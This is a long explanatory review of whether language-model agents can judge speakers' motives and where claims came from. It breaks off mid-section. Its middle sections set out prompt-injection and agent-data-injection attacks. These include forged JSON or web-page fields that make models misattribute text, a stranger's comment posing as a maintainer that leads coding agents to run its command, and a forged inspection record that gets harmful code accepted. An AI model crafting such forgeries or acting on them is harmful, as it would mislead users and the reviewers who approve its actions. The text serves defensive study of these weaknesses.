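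## Can models judge a speaker's motives and competence?

Language models can weigh a speaker's motives sensibly when a short scenario states them, but they are much worse at it in realistic text. Labels that anyone could copy, such as "expert" or the name of a well-known site, also influence them.

The most direct test of whether models can judge a speaker's motives is *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025). They compared models' judgments with a formula from psychology for how much a rational listener should trust advice from someone who may profit from giving it.

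### A rational listener

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, worked out the formula. A speaker gives advice, and the listener then takes one action, *a*, from a set of possible actions, *A*. The listener gains R_L(a) from that action and the speaker gains R_S(a). The speaker cares about a mixture of the two:

R_joint(a) = λ R_L(a) + (1 − λ) R_S(a)

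The number λ is the speaker's benevolence. At 1 the speaker cares only about the listener, and at 0 only about themselves. The speaker chooses what to say, *u*, by imagining a naive listener who takes it at face value:

P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ, A) ∝ exp{β_S Σ_a R_joint(a) π_L(a | u)}

Here π_L(a | u) is the probability that the naive listener takes action *a* after hearing *u*, and Σ adds up the results over all the actions. β_S measures how consistently the speaker picks the most rewarding thing to say, and ∝ means that the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. A vigilant listener knows all this and reasons backwards from the advice:

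P_L(R_L | u) ∝ P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ, A) P(R_S) P(R_L) P(λ)

The last three terms are the listener's prior beliefs about the speaker's gain, the listener's own gain and the speaker's benevolence. A listener who is unsure of the speaker's gain or benevolence sums the results over the possible values.

Suppose a shop sells two laptops, A and B, and only one suits the buyer. Before any advice, each is equally likely to be the right one. The buyer gains 1 from the right laptop and 0 from the wrong one, while the seller earns a commission worth 1 on A and nothing on B. Let β_S be 5, and let the naive buyer always follow advice.

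For a benevolent seller with λ = 0.9, recommending A is worth 1 and recommending B is worth 0 if A suits the buyer, so the seller recommends A with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + 1), or 99.3%. If B suits the buyer, recommending A is worth 0.1 and recommending B is worth 0.9, so that probability falls to 1/(1 + e⁴), or 1.8%. A buyer who hears "A" should therefore be 0.993/(0.993 + 0.018), or about 98%, sure that A is right.

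A self-interested seller, with λ = 0.1, recommends A 99.3% of the time when A suits the buyer and 98.2% of the time when it doesn't. The advice is almost useless, so the buyer stays about 50% sure that A is suitable. The table shows how sure the buyer should be after hearing "A", with and without the commission.

| Seller | Commission on A | No commission |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent (λ = 0.9) | 98% | 99% |
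| Self-interested (λ = 0.1) | 50% | 62% |

The commission hardly matters if the seller is benevolent. A self-interested seller's recommendation is only modestly informative even without a commission, because the seller has little reason to care which laptop the buyer gets. If a self-interested seller gives up the commission by recommending laptop B, the buyer should be 73% sure that B is the right choice.

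People reason much like this. In an experiment from *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), 626 people judged recommendations about credit cards, houses or medicines, and their average answers correlated with the formula's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99. In a second experiment, an incentive raised trust when the speaker and listener shared the pay-off, so people weren't simply distrusting anyone with money at stake.

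A speaker's motives matter even when every statement is true, because checking the statements alone would not catch a misleading omission. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, give the example of an investigator funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not.

### Three tests of language models

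Wu and colleagues first tested whether models treat advice differently from information that nobody meant to give them. They adapted an experiment that Watson and Morgan ran on people in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* Two players estimate how many more blue circles than yellow ones a picture contains, and the first player gets an easier version. The second player guesses, then sees either the first player's advice, which may be dishonest, or the first player's real answer, obtained by spying.

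Like people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved further towards another player's answer when they had spied on it than when the player offered it as advice. They also moved further when the players shared the reward than when they competed for it. Asking the models to reason step by step made them trust both kinds of information more. In three of four cases they then moved more than 60% of the way towards the other player's number, while people moved about 35%. Large shifts may be reasonable, because the models' first guesses were right less often than people's, but that doesn't explain why reasoning made the shifts larger.

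Models might discount a presupposition less than open advice because, like a spied answer, it doesn't look like an attempt to persuade. The experiment used only numbers, so it didn't test this.

The second test used the credit card, house and medicine scenarios, each with 16 combinations of speaker and incentive. In the credit card scenario, a stranger, neighbour, close friend or romantic partner recommended a card and stood to earn a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. The models rated the card, the speaker's benevolence and the value of the bonus to the speaker. The researchers then checked whether the formula could predict the card's rating from the other two.

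| Models | Correlation with people | Correlation with the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3-70B | 0.92 to 0.94 | 0.79 to 0.91 |
| Reasoning models: o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 to 0.86 | 0.33 to 0.72 |
| Small models: Llama 3.1-8B, Llama 3.2-3B, Gemma 3-4B | 0.27 to 0.70 | 0.29 to 0.61 |

DeepSeek-R1's ratings followed the formula reasonably well when the model was the one receiving the advice (0.79), but did not follow it when the model was advising a user (−0.14).

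The high correlations are less impressive than they look because each model rated all 16 combinations in one conversation, which made the differences in bonus and relationship stand out. Any listener who trusted friends more than strangers, and trusted speakers less as the bonus rose, would score well. An agent reading a web page sees one speaker at a time, and the page rarely states the speaker's commission.

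The third test was closer to that situation. The researchers took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked three of the models to rate the product, the channel's trustworthiness and the benefit of the deal to the channel. The correlation with the formula was below 0.2 in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, and slightly negative in two. The fit was generally better for the shortest quarter of the transcripts than for the longest, which suggests that the models take less account of the speaker's motives when there are more other details.

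Adding a sentence that told the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation in all 12 combinations, significantly in eight. GPT-4o improved the most, from −0.01 to 0.31 in one setting. A correlation of 0.31 is still far below the scores in the second test.

A low correlation here doesn't prove that a model was fooled. Nobody measured how good the products were, and a model that judged a product by its description instead of the presenter's motives would also score poorly. Because every segment was a paid advert, the incentives may also have varied too little to predict much.

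### Current models with a dishonest adviser

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the three experiments on current ones. The result for reasoning models most needs repeating, because it came from early ones and most leading models now reason before answering.

The closest follow-up gives little reason to think the problem has gone away. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on three kinds of task: finding a safe download among dangerous websites, choosing the best second-hand listing while avoiding a scam, and picking the code change that fixes a security flaw. During each task, the model received suggestions from GPT-5, which had the right answer and secret instructions either to help or to mislead.

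Without an adviser, the agents succeeded about 71% of the time. A helpful adviser raised this to 91%, and a malicious one cut it to about 31%. When asked, the agents could often tell good advice from bad. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the malicious adviser's recommended actions at −0.47 on average and the helpful adviser's at 0.54. But they did not reliably act on these judgments, a problem that also appeared when models answered questions with false assumptions. The study had only 24 tasks, so the figures for individual models are rough.

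Robinson and colleagues tried to close the gap with what they call a vigilance harness, which keeps the advice away from the model that makes the decision. One query extracts the action that the adviser wants. A second query rates that action's value, *v*, without seeing the advice, and a third chooses an action independently. A formula then updates λ, which here stands for trust in the adviser. If λ starts at 0.5, the researchers' settings give, after the first piece of advice,

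λ = 0.5 + 0.25 v|v|.

When the two actions differ, the agent follows the adviser only if λ is greater than τ, the agent's estimated success rate on its own. If τ is 0.7, *v* must be at least 0.89 for the agent to follow the advice. The harness will therefore ignore most advice, good or bad, in the shopping and coding tasks, which involve a single decision.

The harness recovered 36 of the 41 points that agents lost to malicious advice, but it also removed 17 of the 20 points they gained from helpful advice. Agents therefore scored about as well as they would have with no adviser. A simpler warning that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18 of the points lost to malicious advice and removed 16 of those gained from helpful advice. An agent that can do its task alone can reasonably ignore advisers, but the invoice agent can't work out a supplier's bank account by itself.

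A model asked directly about people's motives may also judge them too kindly. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compares a model's stated ratings of whistleblowers' motives with a reading of its internal activity. For whistleblowers who reported inside their organisation, the stated rating for concern for others was 0.79 and the internal reading was 0.05. The internal reading depends on the texts used to set its scale, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

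### Publishers, websites and experts

Models distinguish between kinds of source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting records about fictional people and things, with each record attributed to an invented source. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

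Repetition overturned this ranking. When the same social media user's record appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's. When two users were named above a single copy of the record, the models still favoured the government's. Repeating the text therefore swayed the models much more than naming a second user did. Telling models in the prompt to ignore repetition usually wasn't enough to prevent this, although extra training reduced the effect in one small model by up to 79%.

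Some models also judge a source's competence by topic. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found that models chose papers labelled as coming from a leading medical journal 96% of the time when the subject was health and 19% when it was computer vision. The models used other credentials inconsistently. Some favoured news outlets with more followers, while others favoured those with fewer, and the effect of an outlet's age depended on whether the text gave its age in years or its founding date.

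An agent can choose a worse search result because it favours the site the result came from. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers. They compared pairs of results in which one result met one more of the user's requirements than the other, and looked at cases where the agent chose only one of the two. When the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the agent typically chose the worse one 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, it chose the worse one 2% of the time.

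Swapping the site names on two equally suitable products changed which one the models chose. They were 19 to 65 percentage points more likely to choose a product under a favoured name. Some of this preference could be sensible, since a site may be reliable in ways that a listing doesn't show. Song and colleagues also showed how such a preference can arise by training models on pairs of products in which an invented site usually had the better one. The models then chose that site's product 70% to 75% of the time when the two were equally good.

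Claims of expertise have a smaller effect, but they can still make models give up correct answers. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about medical, scientific and legal texts, then told them that another assistant disagreed. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0% of its correct answers when the other assistant was anonymous and 16.9% when it was described as a specialist. The other assistant gave no reason in either case.

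Whether changing answers helps depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a share *a* of its answers are correct, and it changes correct answers at rate *h* and wrong ones at rate *b*, its accuracy changes by

(1 − a)b − ah.

A model gains accuracy by revising its answers only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is its initial accuracy, b is the share of wrong answers it corrects, and h is the share of correct answers it abandons. A model that is right 90% of the time must therefore be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a correct one. In one test where the specialist also gave an argument, GPT-4o-mini was right 91.8% of the time at first. It corrected 70.0% of its errors but abandoned 27.7% of its correct answers, so its accuracy fell by 19.7 percentage points.

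This doesn't show that deferring to experts is irrational, because the "expert" always contradicted the model, while a real one would do so mostly when the model was wrong. The newer models were also steadier. Attributing the same arguments to a specialist rather than an anonymous assistant raised reversals by 4 to 6 points in three older models and by about 2 points on average in four newer ones. In a separate test without arguments, Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed its answers.

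We can learn little from these studies about how models treat conflicts of interest disclosed on a web page. In their second test, Wu and colleagues stated the speaker's incentive outright, but in a short scenario. A useful next experiment would add or remove one line, such as a note that the manufacturer paid for a review, and leave the rest of the page unchanged.

### What a liar can't easily copy

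The obvious objection to relying on signs of authority is that liars can display them too. A sign is useful only if honest sources show it more often than dishonest ones:

odds of honesty afterwards = odds beforehand × P(sign | honest) / P(sign | dishonest)

Suppose 90% of genuine invoices have the supplier's logo and usual layout, and 5% of fraudulent ones do. Seeing that design multiplies the odds that an invoice is genuine by 18. Once 90% of fraudulent invoices copy the design, seeing it no longer changes the odds. An agent that learned from older invoices would still treat it as evidence that an invoice is genuine.

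Signs of competence can be very easy to copy. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, found that adding a citation to a claim raised hallucination rates in seven models, whether the citation was real or invented. The prestige of the cited journal made almost no difference. The effect was largest when an invented citation accompanied a *true* claim, so citations seem to disrupt models' judgment in general rather than just making falsehoods more convincing.

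One partial remedy is to judge a source before reading its text. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested how well models judge the authority of websites and found that they did worse when shown the page's text. Filtering documents by authority also made a retrieval system's answers considerably more accurate. However, the study measured authority by PageRank, which is based on links from other sites, so a popular site that is often wrong could still score highly.

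A track record is harder to fake if the agent has observed it. Tang and Lin found that stating that the specialist had a good record made all five models they tested more likely to change their answers, but that statement is just another label. An observed record could come from past deliveries, payments and corrections in the company's own files. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of its value. If someone starts with no opinion about a source and then sees it make *n* true claims and no false ones, the chance that its next claim is true is (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is 90% after eight claims and 99% after 98. But the rule assumes that the next claim is like the earlier ones. A swindler can be honest about small invoices and then lie about a large one, and a supplier with a perfect record on prices may never have reported a change of bank before.

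Verifying a source's identity connects it to its record and exposes it to penalties for lying. In the laptop example, suppose the buyer can trace the self-interested seller, who then loses 2 in refunds and penalties for recommending the wrong laptop. If B suits the buyer, recommending A is now worth −0.9 to the seller and recommending B is worth 0.1, so the seller recommends A only 0.7% of the time. A buyer who hears "A" should therefore be 99% sure that A is the right laptop, up from 50%, even though the seller is as selfish as before.

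A genuine supplier loses money if it gives the wrong account number, so a vigilant reader has good reason to believe the number it gives. A thief can therefore profit by emailing in the supplier's name. Even an agent that judged suppliers' motives and competence perfectly would pay the thief if it mistook the thief's email for the supplier's.

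## Can an agent keep track of where each claim came from?

An agent can reliably track where its information came from only if ordinary code does the tracking. Models that do it themselves now refuse most commands from strangers, but they often mistake a forged sender name for a real one. Source vigilance depends on provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and what it passed through.

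Developers built most existing defences to stop instruction injection, in which planted text works as a command, but each defence also tracks sources. The defences differ in how finely they divide the text and in whether a model or a program divides it.

### Ranking and marking text by origin

The most common defence is to train models on an instruction hierarchy, in which an instruction's authority depends on the channel it came through. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, summarises the rankings that several vendors publish. The model maker's fixed rules come first, followed by the platform's instructions, the developer's and then the user's. Web pages, retrieved documents, uploaded files and tool outputs have no authority, so the model should ignore any command they contain, however official it sounds.

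A model can apply this ranking only if it can identify the channel each passage came through. Developers therefore mark untrusted text, for instance with special tokens or fixed templates. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes spotlighting, a Microsoft marking technique, as a way to isolate untrusted inputs. Marks help only if the model uses them, and Ye and colleagues found that models tend to rely on style and wording instead.

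Even a perfect ranking would determine only which sources may give the agent orders. Knowing that a supplier's email has no authority to give orders doesn't help the invoice agent judge whether the supplier has changed banks. The ranking also gives everything a tool returns the same rank. An email's sender address deserves more trust than its body, because the mail system supplies the address and the sender writes the body, but both arrive as tool output.

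### How often planted commands still work

Planted commands now fail most of the time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a large public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes that test AI. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave the user no hint of it. Attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant.

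Contestants could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers seldom have. But the success rates also count every rough draft, and repeated attempts helped. At least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. The attacks that succeeded against it also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, and one template, with small changes, worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models is not enough, and that developers should also build systems that keep untrusted text away from decisions about which actions to take.

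Those models date from 2025. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a report on the model's safety tests) includes results on 1,130 newer attacks from the same competition series. Gray Swan and its partners had chosen attacks that worked on several models.

| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
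| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt on Sol had the same independent chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 38% of the time, since 1 − 0.969¹⁵ ≈ 0.38. The measured rate was 20.0%, which suggests that the weakness is uneven, with nearly all attempts failing in some scenarios and only a few attempts needed in others.

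Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but OpenAI's own figures also show that attacks succeed far more often through outside content than directly in chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that 2.94% to 3.77% of attacks through outside content succeeded, depending on the GPT-5.6 model, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for the next model, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones.

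Resistance to prompt injection has improved most in browsers. For Claude Opus 4.5 in its Chrome extension, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it covers. Figures from different developers are hard to compare because, according to VentureBeat, the developers test different kinds of agent and report in different units. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

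Planted commands are rare on the open web, though apparently becoming more common. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite Google's finding that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. These counts are a poor guide to the danger a particular agent faces, since an attacker can choose a page or an inbox that the agent is sure to read. They also miss anything the scan doesn't recognise, such as a false claim in an ordinary sentence, which looks like any other text on the web.

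### Why a detector of commands misses a false presupposition

Developers add detectors to catch the commands that training doesn't stop. Anthropic's probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. In one coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With extended reasoning on, the probes cut the share of successful attempts on Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios where any attempt succeeded from 13 to 4.

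A detector like this relies on attacks being worded differently from ordinary text. An honest supplier could write "Use the reference issued when we changed banks" as easily as a thief could, so a detector that stopped 90% of the thieves' emails would stop about 90% of the honest notices too. A company could decide to hold every email that mentions a change of bank because of what is at stake. That might be wise, but the company still wouldn't know which emails are true.

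Another kind of detector checks whether the agent's proposed action fits the user's request. This catches an agent that was asked for a summary and starts forwarding confidential mail. But it would miss the payment to the thief, because the user did ask the agent to pay that supplier's invoice.

There is some evidence that defended models are better at rejecting injected commands that lead to irrelevant results than those that lead to false ones. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wants a workshop announcement written from some notes. An attacker could add a command to the notes that makes the assistant abandon the announcement, or one that only changes the starting time from 10 a.m. to 11 a.m. They tested seven models on tasks from ten datasets, with three attempts per task. Commands meant to produce plausible but wrong answers succeeded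 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points more often than commands meant to produce a fixed, unrelated result. For Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate was 3.2% for the unrelated result and 36.7% for plausible but wrong answers.

Those attacks still contained commands, so they don't show what a presupposition alone would do. The two sets of commands also differed in wording, not just in aim. But if a model accepts a small, relevant change even when a stranger orders it, there is little reason to expect it to resist more when the stranger only takes the change for granted.

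An agent may also get better at resisting commands while still trusting claims too readily. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's system card for those models, notes better resistance to indirect prompt injection. It also notes, as a relative weakness, that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization it can't verify.

Whether a false statement counts as prompt injection depends on the definition. Damianakis and Psounis define an injection as text designed to make the model treat it as a high-authority instruction, which excludes a false claim that the agent merely believes. But the instruction is only one of the six parts by which they classify an injection. The others are its apparent source, how easily an inspector can read it, the reason it gives to comply, the situation it describes and the form of response it asks for. An attacker could state the source, reason or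 situation as fact, or presuppose it in a clause. The definition matters for testing because a benchmark built on the narrow one may leave out false claims that come without commands, and a perfect score would then be no evidence that an agent can handle them.

### Forging the source

An attacker can also fake where a claim came from by planting text that the model mistakes for trusted data, such as a sender's name or an earlier tool result. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this agent data injection in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*.

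They divide what the model reads into instructions, I, and data, D. The data has a trusted part, D_T, which the tool or the agent generates itself, and an untrusted part, D_U, which outsiders can write. The address in an email's sender field belongs to D_T and the body to D_U. The attacker can only add some text, D_A, to the untrusted part, which Choi and colleagues write as D_U ∥ D_A. Instruction injection succeeds when

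LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ∥ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ∥ D_A, (D_T, D_U)).

In words, the model produces nearly the same output as if the attacker's text had been part of its instructions. Agent data injection succeeds when

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ∥ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ∥ D_A, D_U)).

Here the output is nearly the same as if the mail system had supplied the attacker's text. The instructions are unchanged, so the agent still does what the user asked, but with false data. In an attack by content, D_A doesn't move. The model correctly attributes it to an outsider but still treats it as true.

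Forgery works because models read the structure of data loosely. Tools return results in formats where certain characters mark where one item ends and the next begins. An ordinary program recognises only the exact characters, but a model also accepts similar ones, so it can mistake part of an email's body for a separate email from a sender of the attacker's choosing. In JSON, a common format for structured data, rough imitations that no program would accept worked nearly as well as close ones.

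Choi and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment in a list. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the planted data, so ordinary mistakes didn't inflate the rates. The attacks succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time on JSON data and 33.3% to 100.0% on descriptions of web pages. Both OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, failed every web page test. On JSON, forgeries that didn't form a complete item succeeded only 11.8% to 20.0% of the time. An attacker therefore needs to know the format, but can often learn it by running the same agent or reading its code.

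The attacks also worked on real products. In one demonstration, text in a product review made three browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, click a button of the attacker's choice while they were collecting reviews for a summary. In another, a user told a coding agent to apply only the fix that a project's maintainer had recommended, but the agent ran a command from a stranger's comment that appeared to come from a maintainer. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were all vulnerable. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports.

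The second case is striking because the user had given the agent a sensible rule of source vigilance, and the agent followed it.

A third demonstration comes closest to presupposition. The attacker submitted harmful code to a project, with a description containing a forged record of the agent inspecting harmless code. The agent accepted the submission without looking at the real code because it assumed the inspection was already done, much as a clerk who reads "when we changed banks" assumes the change has already happened. For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be a fake record of looking up the supplier's account and finding that it matched.

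Asking a person to approve each action didn't solve the problem. Claude in Chrome asked its user to confirm a click without naming the button. The coding agents explained their commands, but the explanations relied on the forged comment or the forged inspection, so a careful user would probably have approved the commands.

### Labels that a program enforces

Information-flow control moves the record of origins out of the model. A program attaches a label to each piece of data and decides which actions the labelled data may influence. Write L(x) for the set of sources that x depends on. Anything the agent derives from two pieces of data inherits the labels of both:

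L(f(x, y)) = L(x) ∪ L(y).

For the invoice agent, a developer could add the rule that a payment may go ahead only if

L(account) ⊆ {user, supplier records}.

An account number taken from an email has the label {email}, so the program refuses the payment. The program never reads the email's wording, so it refuses whether the thief's email contains a command, an assertion or a presupposition.

CaMeL, one of the systems that Choi and colleagues tested, combines such labels with two models. The main model reads only trusted text and decides which tools to use. Given the user's request, it might plan to search the inbox, extract an amount and an account number from each invoice, and pay it. A second, quarantined model reads the emails and fills in those details, but can't use any tools. Before each tool call, a program checks the labels against the developer's rules. Microsoft's FIDES also uses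 information-flow control, and PYMNTS describes it as preventing indirect prompt injection deterministically, meaning by fixed rules rather than a model's judgment.

Separating the two models would not be enough without the labels. The email can't change the plan, but it supplies the account number that the plan leaves blank.

Labels can also miss an influence that copies nothing. Suppose the company's records list two accounts for a supplier, and a line in the email leads the agent to pick the second. The number itself comes from the records and has a clean label, but the email made the choice. To catch this, the program has to add the email's label to anything the agent chose because of the email:

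L(choice) = L(account 1) ∪ L(account 2) ∪ L(email).

CaMeL's strict mode tracks these indirect influences, but it may block much of what an agent does after reading an email, because most of those actions depend on the email in some way.

### How the defences did against forged data

Choi and colleagues ran 108 agent data injections against an agent based on GPT-5.2, first with no added defence and then with each of several defences.

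| Defence | How it works | Forgeries that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | The model's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Flags text that resembles a planted command | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Asks whether the action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Fixes a plan before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random identifiers | Adds an unpredictable code to each field name | 28.7% |
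| CaMeL without rules | Quarantines untrusted text, with no labels | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal mode | Adds labels and rules | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls by policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | Also tracks indirect influence | 0% |

In the same tests, 935 planted commands succeeded 0.0% to 0.7% of the time, even with no added defence. The contrast probably exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of attack, because the commands came from an existing public benchmark and newer commands succeed more often, as the competition showed. Still, a defence that stops nearly all of the known commands and none of the forgeries is only separating instructions from data.

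The two detectors failed in the ways their designs would suggest. Prompt Guard flagged 326 of the 935 commands but none of the 108 forgeries. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the forgeries and referred the other 14 to a person, but identified the planted data as the problem in only one of those 14. With more training, a detector might learn to recognise the odd structure in these forgeries, but a false presupposition in plain English has no such structure.

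CaMeL's normal mode did little better than CaMeL without rules because of a fault in its code. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool result, the value lost its label. Because of this fault, which Choi and colleagues reported to CaMeL's developers, the 23.1% is a poor measure of what the design could do. The result does show how much the design depends on labels surviving every step.

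Of the remedies that worked, unpredictable identifiers need the least effort. The program adds a random code to each field name or button, and a forger who can't guess the code can't produce a convincing copy. ChatGPT Atlas resisted the click attack for this reason. When Choi and colleagues questioned the six models directly, the codes cut the success rate of forgeries to 0.0–3.0% on JSON and to zero on web pages, as long as the attacker hadn't guessed the code. With a correct guess, the rate on web pages rose to 60.0–100.0%.

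In the agent tests, random codes still let 28.7% of forgeries through. Most of these forgeries added an item to a list, such as a false transaction in an account history, without requesting a particular field. When the agent totalled the list, it included the false item even though the item had the wrong code. The method also needs data with named fields or numbered elements, so it can't protect ordinary prose.

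Stripping suspicious characters from untrusted text worked about as well on JSON but broke things agents need, such as web addresses and file paths. On web pages without an attack, the models' accuracy fell from at least 97.8% to between 67.2% and 80.6%.

Choi and colleagues argue that the lasting remedy is finer isolation that separates trusted from untrusted material inside each tool result. Strict CaMeL, which applies such isolation, stopped every forgery in the test, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defense. Some of that loss may come from a rule that Choi and colleagues added to CaMeL, which restricted what could flow into the agent's final answer. The agent completed 81.4% of tasks with Progent and 83.3% with random codes, but each defense stopped only about half of the forgeries that had worked without it.

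Somebody also has to write the rules. The invoice agent's rule is short because the dangerous action is obvious and the company already has a list of accounts. An assistant with access to a person's mail, calendar, files and browser would need rules for thousands of combinations, and Choi and colleagues know of no practical way to generate such rules automatically with high accuracy.

### What a label can't settle

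An origin label can prevent an email from determining who gets paid, but it can't show whether the email is true. The rule for the invoice agent therefore blocks a change of bank details whether it comes from a thief or an honest supplier. An honest change can go through only after someone confirms it another way, such as by calling a number already on file, and records the new account as confirmed. This takes longer, but the delay is worthwhile for a payment.

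Other tasks don't have a dangerous action to guard. Suppose a manager asks the agent which suppliers have changed banks this year. The answer has to come from the suppliers' emails, so the agent can't do the task unless the rules allow untrusted data into the answer, and then false claims can get in too. The false summary in *DRNOISE* poses the same difficulty. An agent could label that document with the correct publisher and still give the wrong answer.

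A correct label can help a thief who has broken into the supplier's mailbox, because the thief's messages come from the supplier's real address. A correct label can also mislead when an honest colleague forwards a stranger's message, unless the program keeps the original writer's label as well as the colleague's. An agent can also lose a label when it saves a claim as a note.

A label is still useful to a reader who sees it. An agent that reports "Since changing banks, the supplier has issued two invoices" presents the change of banks as settled fact. If the program makes the agent add that this claim comes only from an email, the manager knows the source and can decide whether to accept it. Similarly, if an approval screen showed that a new account number came from an email and differed from the one in the company's records, the reviewer would have a reason to telephone the supplier. The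 program would have to write that notice from its own labels, because an agent that had mistaken a forged record for a real one would write a reassuring explanation.

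## Can an agent detect false claims by checking them for coherence?

Coherence checking catches careless falsehoods, but a false claim that fits everything the agent can see will pass. Suppose an agent reads that a supplier has changed banks. An origin label can show that the claim comes only from an email. To judge whether the claim is true, the agent has to compare it with the rest of the email, what the model learned in training, or other documents.

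### Impossible statistics in a group chat

A text that contradicts itself should be the easiest to catch, because the agent needs no other source. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether models notice contradictions while doing another task. Six models were given a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, and were asked for a single best estimate. The number was a company's customer retention rate, the return on an advertising campaign, or the share of a county's population with a disease.

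One source, an analyst, sometimes gave only a number and sometimes added a plausible description of the method, with or without statistics. In the crucial version, the analyst described the same method but gave impossible statistics. For example, the analyst claimed to have studied 2,400 accounts and to be 95% confident that the company kept between 74.97% and 75.03% of its customers. A simple random sample of that size would give a range of about 73.3% to 76.7%, and a range as narrow as the analyst's would require about eight million accounts.

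Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with a source preference index:

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's, and c is the average of the other sources. The index is 0 if the model's estimate matches that average and 1 if it matches the analyst's number. In one run, the other sources averaged about 82% and the analyst gave 49%, with an impossibly narrow range. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the range suspicious in its reasoning but still estimated 52–55%, an index of 0.82 to 0.91.

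When the researchers showed models the analyst's message alone and asked for a statistical review, the models often identified the flaw. All six named the impossible range in at least 95% of reviews. Five named the disease scenario's impossibly high correlation in at least 75%, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 20%. No model pointed out the advertising flaw in more than 23% of reviews. In that scenario, the analyst reported a p-value (the probability of so strong a result by chance) of 0.00003, but had split 14 regions into two groups of seven, which can be done in 3,432 ways, so the p-value could not be lower than 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The models also criticised every valid message. Their ability to name flaws when asked to look for them therefore doesn't show that they could tell good reports from bad ones.

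In the chat, this ability mostly went unused. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, describing a plausible method was enough to move the models most of the way to the analyst's number. Valid statistics moved them further, and impossible statistics had about 74% of that additional effect:

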